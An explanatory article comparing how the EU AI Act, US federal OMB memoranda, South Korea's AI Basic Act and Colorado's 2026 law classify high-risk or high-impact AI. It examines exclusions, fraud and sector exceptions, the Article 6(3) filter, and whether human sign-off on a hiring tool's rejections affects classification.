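# How AI systems are classified as high-impact, and how much human oversight counts

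## What a high-impact determination decides

Governments have begun to apply stricter rules to artificial intelligence whose output feeds into decisions that can seriously affect someone, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical treatment. US federal policy and South Korean law call this high-impact AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a corresponding category called high-risk AI systems. A determination is the decision about whether a particular system or use belongs in the category. If it does, the organisations that build and use it take on extra duties, including testing the system and having people oversee it.

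The current US definition comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes management rules for federal agencies. The memorandum, usually cited as M-25-21, defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of six things: civil rights, liberties or privacy; access to schooling, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; infrastructure and public safety; or strategic assets, including classified information.

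The European Commission, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), describes two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk in the EU. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under EU product law. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and migration. The Commission presents the category as limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

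Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI*, a comparison of US policies for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that agencies may still use high-impact systems once they have the required safeguards in place. A determination does not settle whether a use is legal. The Commission warns that a system listed among its worked examples can still break another law.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. A screening tool recommends rejecting 600, and a staff member approves each rejection before it takes effect. In the EU, sifting CVs is a high-risk purpose, as the legal blog Data Protection Report notes in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). In the US, Vought's list of uses that agencies presume to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs. M-25-21 governs only federal agencies' own use of AI, so it does not cover a private American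 employer using the same tool.

### Who decides, and when

In both systems, an organisation that will carry some of the duties makes the first decision. In the EU this is the provider, which develops or markets the AI system. The provider assesses its own product, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the assessment. The classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the provider needs an answer by the time it writes them.

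The employer in the example is a deployer, the EU's word for a body that uses a system. Normally it inherits the provider's classification. But according to the Commission, it also takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk tool, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to reject applicants would be changing the chatbot's purpose in this way.

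In the US, the agency that uses the AI decides whether a use is high-impact. Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who must set up a process for making and documenting determinations. An official who concludes that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the Chief AI Officer can reverse the conclusion at any time. Agencies have built quite different processes. Langevin found that the Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, the General Services Administration sends possible cases to an AI safety team, and the Department of Labor assigns a risk category through an assessment form. At the much smaller Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, the governance body was still working out its procedure. She worries that the protection people get will depend on how well staffed the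 agency is.

This arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. A provider that classifies its screening tool as high-risk takes on work that a competitor avoids by reading the rules more optimistically, and the applicants have no say in either decision. Wrongly leaving a system out of the category is also harder to notice than wrongly including it, because the testing and documentation that might have exposed the mistake are never done. The main check on these decisions is supervision by authorities or by a Chief AI Officer.

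A US agency must finish an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact use, so it has to make the determination before the assessment. Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that their high-impact uses met the requirements. The EU's duties have not begun to apply, because legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. Systems that reached the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

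The Commission's interpretation of the EU category is provisional. It published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably still rely on it.

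### The duties that follow

A US agency that uses AI for a high-impact purpose must follow seven minimum practices. It must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and includes comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system. The other five practices are monitoring the system in use, training its operators, arranging human oversight, offering those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and taking feedback from users and the public.

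An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the AI. The Chief AI Officer can waive individual requirements in writing and can exempt small, time-limited pilots by certifying them.

The agency would have to test the screening tool before using it on real applicants. If the vendor will not share its source code or data, the agency can instead run sample applications through the tool and study the results. Someone must also sign the impact assessment to accept the risk of using the tool. That signature covers the whole system and comes before the first application, while the staff member's 600 signatures each cover one person.

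The EU's list is broadly similar. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) mentions risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. Deployers have fewer obligations. According to Data Protection Report, these include telling people that AI plays a part in decisions about them and assigning competent staff to oversee the AI.

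### Whether the signature should count

The employer might reasonably object to all this. The tool only advises, and a person who is free to disagree with it makes the final decision on every rejection. If that person reads each application carefully, they catch the tool's mistakes, and duties designed for decisions that rest on a machine's output add cost but little protection.

A signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the application. Signing off 600 applications takes ten hours at one minute each, but 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, at ten minutes each. The employer presumably bought the tool to save that time, so reviewers are under pressure to do only a nominal review, approving the outputs without independently examining the cases. Even a reviewer with enough time may defer too much. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use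 of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the OMB memorandum that M-25-21 later replaced, defined automation bias as the tendency to favour an automated suggestion more than one should and fail to look for evidence against it.

Careful review of each file also has a limit, because the reviewer sees the 600 rejections one at a time. If the tool rejects women at a higher rate than equally qualified men, for example, the reviewer can't see this in any single file. Detecting it requires a comparison that includes the 400 applications nobody has to sign. Testing and monitoring can find such a pattern, so the other duties are still needed even when review is honest and competent and reduces individual mistakes.

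Human oversight can be a reason not to classify a system as high-impact, or a duty that applies once the system is classified that way. People who argue that their system has "a human in the loop" often confuse the two. In the EU, oversight matters only after classification. The Commission's position, as Data Protection Report quotes it, is that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a person's involvement cannot change the purpose or the area for which the provider intends the system. Once the system is classified as high-risk, human oversight is compulsory under Article 14 of the AI Act, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

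US federal policy also requires human oversight after a use is classified as high-impact. For the classification itself, Vought says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. He adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without meeting the definition if its output is not really a principal basis for the decision. A reviewer can therefore affect the classification only by changing what the decision is based on.

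If a human signature could keep a system from being classified as high-impact, the employer would escape the duties, such as training and oversight, that are supposed to make the signature mean something. One argument for the exemption is that it rewards employers for investing in proper review, and that without it they would pay for a reviewer and get nothing in return. I think this argument mostly fails in the EU and in US agencies, where classified systems need human oversight anyway. A better argument for giving human involvement some weight is that duties should be proportionate, and a tool that barely influences a careful reviewer does not obviously need all of them.

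Rules differ in how far they accept this argument, and the table shows what four approaches would mean for the screening tool.

| Weight of human involvement in classification | What it means for the 600 signed rejections |
|---|---|
| None (EU) | The tool's intended purpose decides the matter, whoever signs the rejections. |
| Only through its effect on what justifies the decision (US federal agencies) | The signatures matter only if the signer's own assessment, and not the tool's recommendation, supplies the main grounds for rejection. |
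| One factor among several | The signer's role goes into the balance with other considerations, such as how badly a wrong rejection would hurt the applicant. |
| Decisive | Enough human involvement takes the tool outside the rule, so the argument is about how much is enough. |

### From two US categories to one

The US approach took its present form in two steps. The first was M-24-10, issued in March 2024 by Shalanda Young, then director of OMB. It classified AI as rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation, with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical services. It classified AI as safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or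 strategic assets.

Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for either category and six more for rights-impacting AI. A federal agency using our screening tool would have had to follow all fifteen. The extra six included checking whether the tool performed differently across demographic groups, notifying people of adverse decisions, and letting them opt out in favour of a human where practicable.

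President Trump signed a new executive order on AI in January 2025, and on 3 April Vought replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into "high-impact". In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) attribute the replacement partly to the new administration's rejection of the old focus on equity, but they find it more striking how much survived, and call the set of covered AI "largely consistent" between the memoranda. Friedler worked on M-24-10, so she has some stake in its survival. Brookings takes a similar view in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

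Langevin sees more of a change, and on the duties the texts mostly support her. The opt-out and the duty to notify people of adverse decisions are gone. Agencies must still document possible effects on civil rights, but the separate instruction to test for disparities between groups has been removed. I think she is mistaken about waivers. The new standard lets an agency waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. She describes this as more permissive than the old standard, but Young's memorandum has the same wording.

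The drop from fifteen practices to seven also overstates the cut, because Vought merged some of the old practices into others. Independent review, for instance, is now part of the impact assessment.

Vought also dropped elections and education from the list of presumed uses, as Friedler and Selbst note, and the list no longer includes detecting emotions or making recommendations about child custody. Pre-employment screening stayed, but the presumption was narrowed from AI that agencies used "to control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, under M-24-10, to AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision, under M-25-21.

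Read literally, this means that an agency must conclude that its screening tool is a principal basis for the rejections before the presumption applies, so the presumption adds little. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Vought writes that the listed categories are "automatically presumed" to be high-impact, so an agency could also defend the broader reading.

Vought's memorandum states that a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Young's instructions for classifying a system include no such statement, although both directors wrote that the risks of using AI exist whether or not a person oversees the decision. Young, however, required agencies to train operators to resist automation bias, while Vought kept the training but did not mention the bias.

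## Sectors and uses that the rules leave out

An organisation that wants to know whether its AI is high-impact should first check whether the rules cover that use. If they don't, the classification doesn't depend on how badly a mistake would hurt someone or how carefully a person checks the output. Legislators leave things out in four ways. They may exclude a whole field, such as defence, or leave a sector to its existing regulator. They may make an exception within a listed use, so that software for scoring borrowers is covered but software for spotting forged payslips is not. They may also write a rule that protects people but not companies.

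Exclusions also differ in how much of the law they remove. The EU AI Act does not apply to purely military systems at all, so even its outright bans don't cover them. A fraud detector excluded from the high-risk list is still subject to those bans. They have applied since 2 February 2025 and cover, for example, most emotion recognition in the workplace, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

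### Defence, national security and research

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that organisations market, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and security services. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked with the changes legislators made in July 2026, shows the exclusion unchanged.

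Legislators explained the exclusion in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and legislators considered international law a better framework for AI connected with lethal force. They also cited the operational needs of security work, including secrecy. But secrecy alone would not require such a broad exclusion. Police and border authorities also need secrecy, and the Act lets them register high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

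The main weakness of the national security exclusion is that the organisation that benefits from it also decides whether its purpose qualifies. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption for listed systems that do only limited tasks must document why. A security service that calls its purpose national security does not have to keep such a record under the Act, and the people its system affects may never learn that the system exists. If they do, they can still rely on national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights.

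The word "exclusively" narrows the Act's military exclusion. Suppose an army buys the screening tool from the earlier example, which the vendor also sells to hospitals and shops. The tool must meet the high-risk requirements for those other sales. The army's own use is harder to classify, because the Act also excludes a system "in so far" as it is used exclusively for military purposes. Choosing soldiers might count as a military purpose and choosing canteen staff looks like ordinary recruitment, but both cases are unclear from the article.

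In the US, Vought's memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from some requirements. Separate policies govern national security systems, which a federal information security statute defines to include systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, and systems that hold classified information. A system critical to a military or intelligence mission also qualifies, unless it is routine business software, such as software for managing personnel. The Department of Defense would therefore normally have to follow Vought's rules if it used an unclassified tool to screen civilian applicants. Federal law against employment discrimination protects those applicants in either case.

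South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026), does not cover AI developed and used solely for defence or national security. The government specifies by decree which AI is exempt. Because the exemption refers to development as well as use, it probably would not cover an ordinary commercial hiring tool bought by an army.

Research is excluded for a different reason, so that people can experiment before they know whether they have a product. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems developed solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market. The vendor of the screening tool could therefore train and test it on old applications without meeting the high-risk requirements, although data protection law would still govern its use of the CVs. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world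 conditions, so the Act would apply once an employer tried the tool on live applicants, even if the vendor called the trial research.

Vought's rules exclude AI that US agencies use for basic research. A trial on real applicants is not basic research, so an agency running one would have to follow the minimum practices or get its Chief AI Officer to certify the trial as a pilot.

EU legislators also exempted free and open-source AI, again to encourage innovation, but the exemption does not cover high-risk systems. Publishing the screening tool's code would therefore not exempt it.

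### Sectors left to their own regulator

A carmaker already has to prove to a regulator that its brakes are safe. If the brakes contain AI, a second set of tests and documents under an AI law may cost a lot and add little. Legislators in the EU, South Korea and Colorado have all accepted some version of this argument but acted on it differently.

Annex I of the EU AI Act lists the product-safety laws that can make an AI system high-risk. The AI Act applies alongside the laws in Section A, which cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B lists laws on products such as cars and aircraft. AI in those products can still be high-risk, but almost none of the AI Act's duties apply to it directly. Instead, manufacturers are supposed to face the requirements through the car and aircraft rules, as the Commission takes the AI Act into account when it updates them.

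The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the official reasons as the "specific nature" of the machinery sector and the need to simplify the rules. Manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, and legislators want those provisions to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, neither set of AI requirements will apply to manufacturers, but the ordinary machinery rules still will.

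Legislators made a smaller change for products that stayed in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip a requirement of the AI Act because product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies this as a way to cut duplication without lowering protection. Human oversight is among the requirements that can be limited this way, so a maker of medical devices might be able to meet that duty entirely through medical device law.

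Product-safety regulators have the most experience with physical injury, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. An inspector who knows how to check whether a robot arm can crush a hand may be less prepared to check whether the software treats workers unequally. The exclusion, however, applies only to AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, not to the uses listed in Annex III. If a machine's software also scores how well each worker performs, that scoring can still be high-risk because it is a tool for managing workers. A carmaker that screens job applicants with AI has the same duties as any other employer that does so.

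The South Korean government wanted to avoid what it regarded as redundant regulation, so it consulted the authorities for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and data protection, among others. Under the resulting rule, a company that fulfils its duties under certain other statutes, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, counts as having fulfilled the corresponding duties in the AI Basic Act. Its AI remains high-impact, but the company has to prove its compliance only once.

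IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* described the draft decree implementing the Act as promoting industry so thoroughly that the law's regulatory functions became "largely symbolic", partly because the government had minimised the law's reach. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that some called the result "effectively unregulated", while others thought it would still damage competitiveness.

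The rule on equivalent duties is easier to defend if the other statute deals with the same risk, as a medical product law does when it makes a company test its software on patients. The rule would be hard to justify if a company could rely on an unrelated statute. Ordinary law also continues to apply to AI services, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* points out. An employer that uses a screening tool, for example, must still comply with data protection law.

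In 2024 Colorado passed a general law on high-risk AI, but legislators repeatedly postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado Legislature Passes Bill to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) advises companies to treat that date as fixed, since the legislature does not meet again until 11 January.

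The new law treats insurers, health bodies and banks in three different ways:

- **Insurers.** Colorado already has a statute against unfair discrimination through insurers' algorithms and outside data. An insurer subject to that statute counts as complying with the new law "in the practice of insurance".
- **Health bodies.** Most of the law does not apply to hospitals, health plans and others that come under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. They must still tell patients in general terms that they use such technology. If they use it to decide who gets financial assistance, they must also explain its role and how to request a correction. Most of the law also does not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees.
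- **Banks.** The 2024 law let a bank claim full compliance if its regulator already held it to equivalent standards. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* points out that legislators removed this exemption and did not replace it with one for companies under the federal financial privacy law.

The insurers' exemption has the best justification, because the older statute deals with the same problem. The exemption for health bodies is weaker. HIPAA protects the privacy and security of patients' information, but a hospital can keep its records private while its software ranks patients unfairly. Legislators left in place the section on liability for discrimination, and anti-discrimination law applies regardless of a hospital's status under the new law. But patients have to suspect discrimination before they can use either, and the exemption removes notices that might have raised that suspicion.

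Lenders lost their full exemption from the Colorado law but gained a paperwork shortcut. Holland & Knight (2026) lists them among the sectors that gained accommodations, while Cooley emphasises what banks lost. When a lender refuses credit, federal law already requires it to send the applicant a notice. That notice can now serve for the Colorado law as well, provided it also meets Colorado's own requirements, though Cooley writes as if the federal notice were enough by itself. The law that banks are losing their exemption from is also much lighter than it was, since it no longer includes duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments.

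Legislators expressly kept employment decisions by insurers and hospitals within the law. A hospital that uses the screening tool to choose nurses has the same duties as a shop hiring staff, though it would avoid most of them if it used similar software to rank patients. This makes sense because neither insurance law nor HIPAA was written for job applicants. Nixon Peabody warns other regulated companies not to assume that their exemptions are complete, because the attorney general may narrow them through rules.

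### Exceptions inside a listed use

In the EU, AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score is high-risk unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a tool that detects forged identity documents or altered bank statements. Such a tool is exempt only if fraud detection is its main purpose, but it then remains exempt even when the lender later uses its output to assess the applicant's creditworthiness.

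The Commission distinguishes between looking for anomalies and judging whether someone can or will repay. These tasks do differ, but the difference matters less to applicants, who may lose a loan because the tool wrongly flags a genuine payslip, just as they may because of a low score.

The Act's high-risk entry on credit has an exception for fraud detection, but its entry on public benefits does not. The Commission considers a tool that flags possible fraud in sickness benefit applications to be high-risk, even though a case handler assesses each flagged claim. It reasons that a flag can expose the claim to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A flag on a loan application can do the same, so the exception for credit looks odd.

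The entry on employment has no fraud exception either. If the vendor of the screening tool added a check for fake diplomas, the whole tool would remain high-risk. A separate program that only checked diplomas might qualify for the Article 6(3) filter, but that would depend on its task, not on any rule about fraud.

The credit exception does not cover systems that detect money laundering, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud. These systems are usually not high-risk anyway, since they do not assess creditworthiness. That changes if the provider links such a system to credit assessment and intends it to serve both purposes.

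Colorado's legislators went further and excluded "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from the definition of a consequential decision, without limiting the exclusion to lending. A benefits office in Colorado could argue that its fraud flags fall outside the law, although the same tool would be high-risk in the EU. That argument might fail, because the definition goes on to mention identity verification, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether that legal requirement applies to the whole list. Similar exclusions cover tools that companies use against money laundering or to comply with sanctions. Legislators also excused companies from disclosures that would compromise their fraud prevention, since an explanation that helps applicants correct mistakes can also help fraudsters avoid the next check.

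The EU also exempts biometric verification from the high-risk list if its sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Such a system compares a person's data with data they provided earlier, as a phone does when it unlocks. Remote biometric identification, which is high-risk, finds out who someone is by comparing their face, for example, with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Legislators reasoned in the recitals that verification has a minor impact compared with systems that can process many people's data without their involvement.

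The rules make a similar distinction in border control, where systems that identify people are high-risk but those that verify travel documents are not. Errors there can do more harm than errors on a phone. If a passport gate wrongly rejects travellers from one ethnic group more often, those travellers will face more questioning, and the high-risk rules do not require the provider to test for this. Data protection law still applies and gives biometric data extra protection.

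Some uses fall outside the list because the Commission does not consider the service essential. It counts mortgages, ordinary loans and overdrafts as essential, but not premium credit cards, holiday loans or borrowing to trade securities. The provider has to show that its system is solely for non-essential services, and a system intended for both kinds is high-risk. In insurance, only life and health cover are on the list, so a tool that prices car insurance is left out, even when the driver needs a car to get to work.

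### People and companies

Several entries in Annex III apply only to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. The limit exists because these entries are meant to protect people's livelihoods and access to services. The table shows how the European Commission applies the limit to credit.

| What the AI system assesses | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
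| A person applying for a mortgage | Yes | The system evaluates a natural person's access to an essential service. |
| A company, from its balance sheet and financial statements | No | The system does not evaluate anyone's personal finances. |
| An owner whose creditworthiness backs a loan to their company | No | The company is the primary beneficiary of the loan. |
| The owner of an unincorporated business, from business data only | No | The system is not intended to evaluate a natural person. |
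| Both people and companies | Yes | It is enough that evaluating people is one of the system's purposes. |

The two examples about owners are the hardest to defend. The Commission looks only at who receives the money, but an owner who guarantees a company's loan may lose their home if the company fails, and the lender examines their finances for that reason. The example of the unincorporated business is even stranger, because the Commission also says that sole traders count as natural persons in their commercial activities. A sole trader and their business are usually the same person in law, and the trader owes the business's debts personally. A provider could avoid the high-risk category by using only business data in its system, even though a refusal would affect the same person. The Commission may clarify this in the final guidelines. Until then, data protection law protects owners more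 dependably, because it covers their personal data whoever receives the loan.

US federal policy covers effects on companies as well as individuals. Vought's definition includes effects on an entity's access to credit and government programmes, so an agency that used AI to decide on loans to small companies could not avoid a high-impact determination just because the borrowers were companies. Colorado's law, like the EU's entry on credit, protects only individuals.

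The limit to natural persons rarely matters in recruitment, because job applicants are human beings, but it can matter when a company hires freelancers. Annex III covers access to self-employment, and the Commission counts consultants, designers and journalists as natural persons even when they act professionally. A tool that ranked freelance designers would probably be high-risk in the EU, while one that ranked bids from design agencies would not. Colorado's employment category covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship, so it would cover neither tool.

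## Classification by intended purpose in the EU, where human involvement has no weight

If no exclusion applies, a provider in the EU turns to Article 6 of the AI Act. A system can be high-risk under product law (Article 6(1)) or because its use is listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)). Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that do only limited tasks, an exemption that lawyers and officials call the filter. The screening tool is high-risk because Annex III lists its use.

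The best guide to Article 6 is a set of draft guidelines from the European Commission. The Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 but wanted more time to provide legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. It released the draft in May, and Legal 500 reports that it had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026. Legislators amended Article 6 in July, but only the part on products, so the text on listed uses and the filter has not changed since the Commission wrote its draft.

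### Products and safety components

Article 6(1) covers products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components, if an outside body must check the product before sale (a third-party conformity assessment).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component. Legislators thought the old definition was unclear and could make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

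Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* cites an example from the Commission's draft of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Even if the provider describes the software purely as a way to save energy, it is a safety component because a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. The Commission wrote this example before legislators changed the definition, but the new wording leads to the same result.

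Some manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are official technical standards that create a presumption of legal compliance. Mondaq reports that some companies hoped this option would keep their products out of the high-risk category, but the Commission rejected that reading. Legislators have since confirmed that a high-risk classification does not remove the option. To use it, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's own requirements.

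The definition of a safety component does not mention human supervision. A manufacturer might still argue that a failure endangers nobody if an attendant would catch it in time. That argument is more plausible for a lift with a permanent operator than for a boiler in an empty house. The Commission's statement that human involvement has no effect on classification concerns only the uses in Annex III, so it does not settle this question.

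### Listed uses and the provider's stated purpose

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if its intended purpose matches a specific use on the list. For example, the list includes software that decides who gets into a school but not software that draws up the school's timetable. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under Article 7.

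Recruitment is one of the clearer cases of high-risk use. Besides CV sifting, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists automated ranking of candidates and evaluation of job interviews as typical high-risk uses.

Because the intended purpose depends on what the provider writes, a provider might try to avoid the high-risk category through careful wording. Under its draft, the Commission treats high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes it. For example, a vendor could not avoid the category by banning recruitment in its contract while demonstrating on its website how to shortlist applicants.

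The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which falls outside the intended purpose. A chatbot therefore does not become high-risk just because its provider can foresee that some employers will misuse it to reject applicants, as long as the provider has clearly excluded that use in all its materials.

An employer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must normally help a new provider, and the July amendments specify that this includes technical documentation and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

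### What the Commission says about human involvement

The Commission states in paragraph 70 of the draft that a system's classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. Human involvement cannot change that purpose. The tool in our example is intended to sift job applications, whether a recruiter signs all 600 rejections or none.

Paragraph 71 gives human involvement a small role in the filter. Whether the filter applies depends on the system's tasks, and the work people do can help show that those tasks are procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves something a person has already finished. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to be involved. A recruitment tool that recommends whom to reject still does so when the vendor's manual requires a recruiter to approve every rejection. Its task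 would change if the vendor removed the recommendations and the tool only copied job titles and dates into a table.

The two Legal 500 articles differ slightly on whether human involvement affects classification. The general article calls human oversight a duty and not a criterion for classification, which matches paragraph 70. The recruitment article calls the AI's actual influence on employment decisions the key consideration, and says that a human decision-maker will "not necessarily" prevent a high-risk classification. An employer could infer that a sufficiently independent recruiter might prevent it. That is wrong under paragraph 70, because influence matters only when the provider relies on the filter.

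### The four filter conditions

Legislators added the filter because some systems on the list have little effect on decisions. According to recital 53, a system that meets one of the filter's conditions typically does not "materially influence" the outcome, meaning it does not affect the substance of the decision. The system needs to meet only one condition, and the provider itself assesses whether it does.

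The Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says that risk is not assessed separately. A system that meets a condition can therefore be exempt even if some risk remains, and a provider whose system meets none of them cannot get an exemption by arguing that the system is harmless.

A system meets the "narrow procedural task" condition if it sorts school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for, using information in the application, or if it scans visa files, puts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The visa system would not meet the condition if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", or scored them, because that involves judging what matters to the decision. The Commission also accepts a system that spots incomplete forms so that staff can return them. Although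 this can delay an application, the system only checks whether something is missing.

**Improving the result of a completed human activity.** A person must already have finished the work and reached a result. A system can qualify if it finds contradictions in a finished report or links an official's conclusions to the evidence for them. A system that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one does not qualify. The Commission notes that legislators chose the word "improve" and not "review", and says the improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. In hiring, software that polishes the wording of a recruiter's rejection letter could qualify, but the screening tool could not, because it makes its recommendation before the recruiter has done anything.

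**Detecting patterns in earlier decisions.** A benefits office could use AI to compare officials' completed eligibility checks with past decisions and find inconsistencies. This would qualify if the system did not propose outcomes for live cases or evaluate the officials. It would not qualify if the system worked out criteria from past decisions and used them to propose a new assessment.

This condition gives the AI more influence than the others do, because its findings can lead someone to change a completed assessment. The Act therefore requires "proper human review" before any such change. According to the Commission, the reviewer must consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the AI's output, and the system must give information about a discrepancy, not just flag it. So human review does have some weight in Article 6, but only after a person has already assessed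 the case without the AI. Paragraph 71 omits this condition from its list of ways human involvement can help.

To count as performing a **preparatory task**, a system must do its work before the assessment begins. It can show an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, because this is general information and not an evaluation of the case. It does not qualify if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation, even if the official is free to ignore it.

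Recital 53 lists searching as a preparatory task, which makes some recruitment software hard to classify. A search that finds every CV containing the word "welding" seems preparatory, but one that puts the most suitable welders at the top also ranks candidates, and a provider would have trouble arguing that it is only a search.

If the filter applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has the duties that follow from a high-risk classification, including human oversight. The provider must still document its assessment and register the system.

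### Profiling and combined systems

A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Using someone's age or height to predict how they will behave is profiling, but simply grouping people by those characteristics is not necessarily.

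Most hiring tools that assess an applicant's suitability will therefore be high-risk, regardless of their other features. The exception can also apply when a system profiles staff. The Commission's example is a system that detects deviations from a company's past hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The pattern-detection condition might cover the first task, but the system cannot use the filter because it profiles the recruiters.

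The profiling exception makes the filter much less useful in areas where systems are meant to evaluate people, but it matters less for systems that assess things. The Commission's example is a customs system that uses the description, route and payment method of goods to predict whether they will break import rules, which does not amount to profiling.

A provider might try to get around these limits by dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts, such as one program that extracts information from CVs, a second that compares it with the job description and a third that writes rejection emails. The Commission would assess them as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. The extraction program would then lose an exemption it could have had on its own. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the same applies to agentic AI, in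 which several AI components coordinate and take linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Under paragraph 76, genuinely separable parts can still qualify for the filter if they perform strictly procedural or preparatory tasks and do not feed results into the examination of a case. A program that sorts incoming mail by department might qualify even if the employer also owns a ranking tool.

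The Commission is less careful in paragraph 90, where it writes that a system cannot use the filter if it is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would make a duplicate checker high-risk just because an agent runs it. Paragraph 75 is more sensible, because the test there is what the combined system is for. The Commission could fix the inconsistency in the final version.

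It is also unclear who would be responsible if an employer bought the extraction program from one company and the ranking program from another, then connected them. The extraction company may have classified its own program correctly. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility is shared between companies in such cases.

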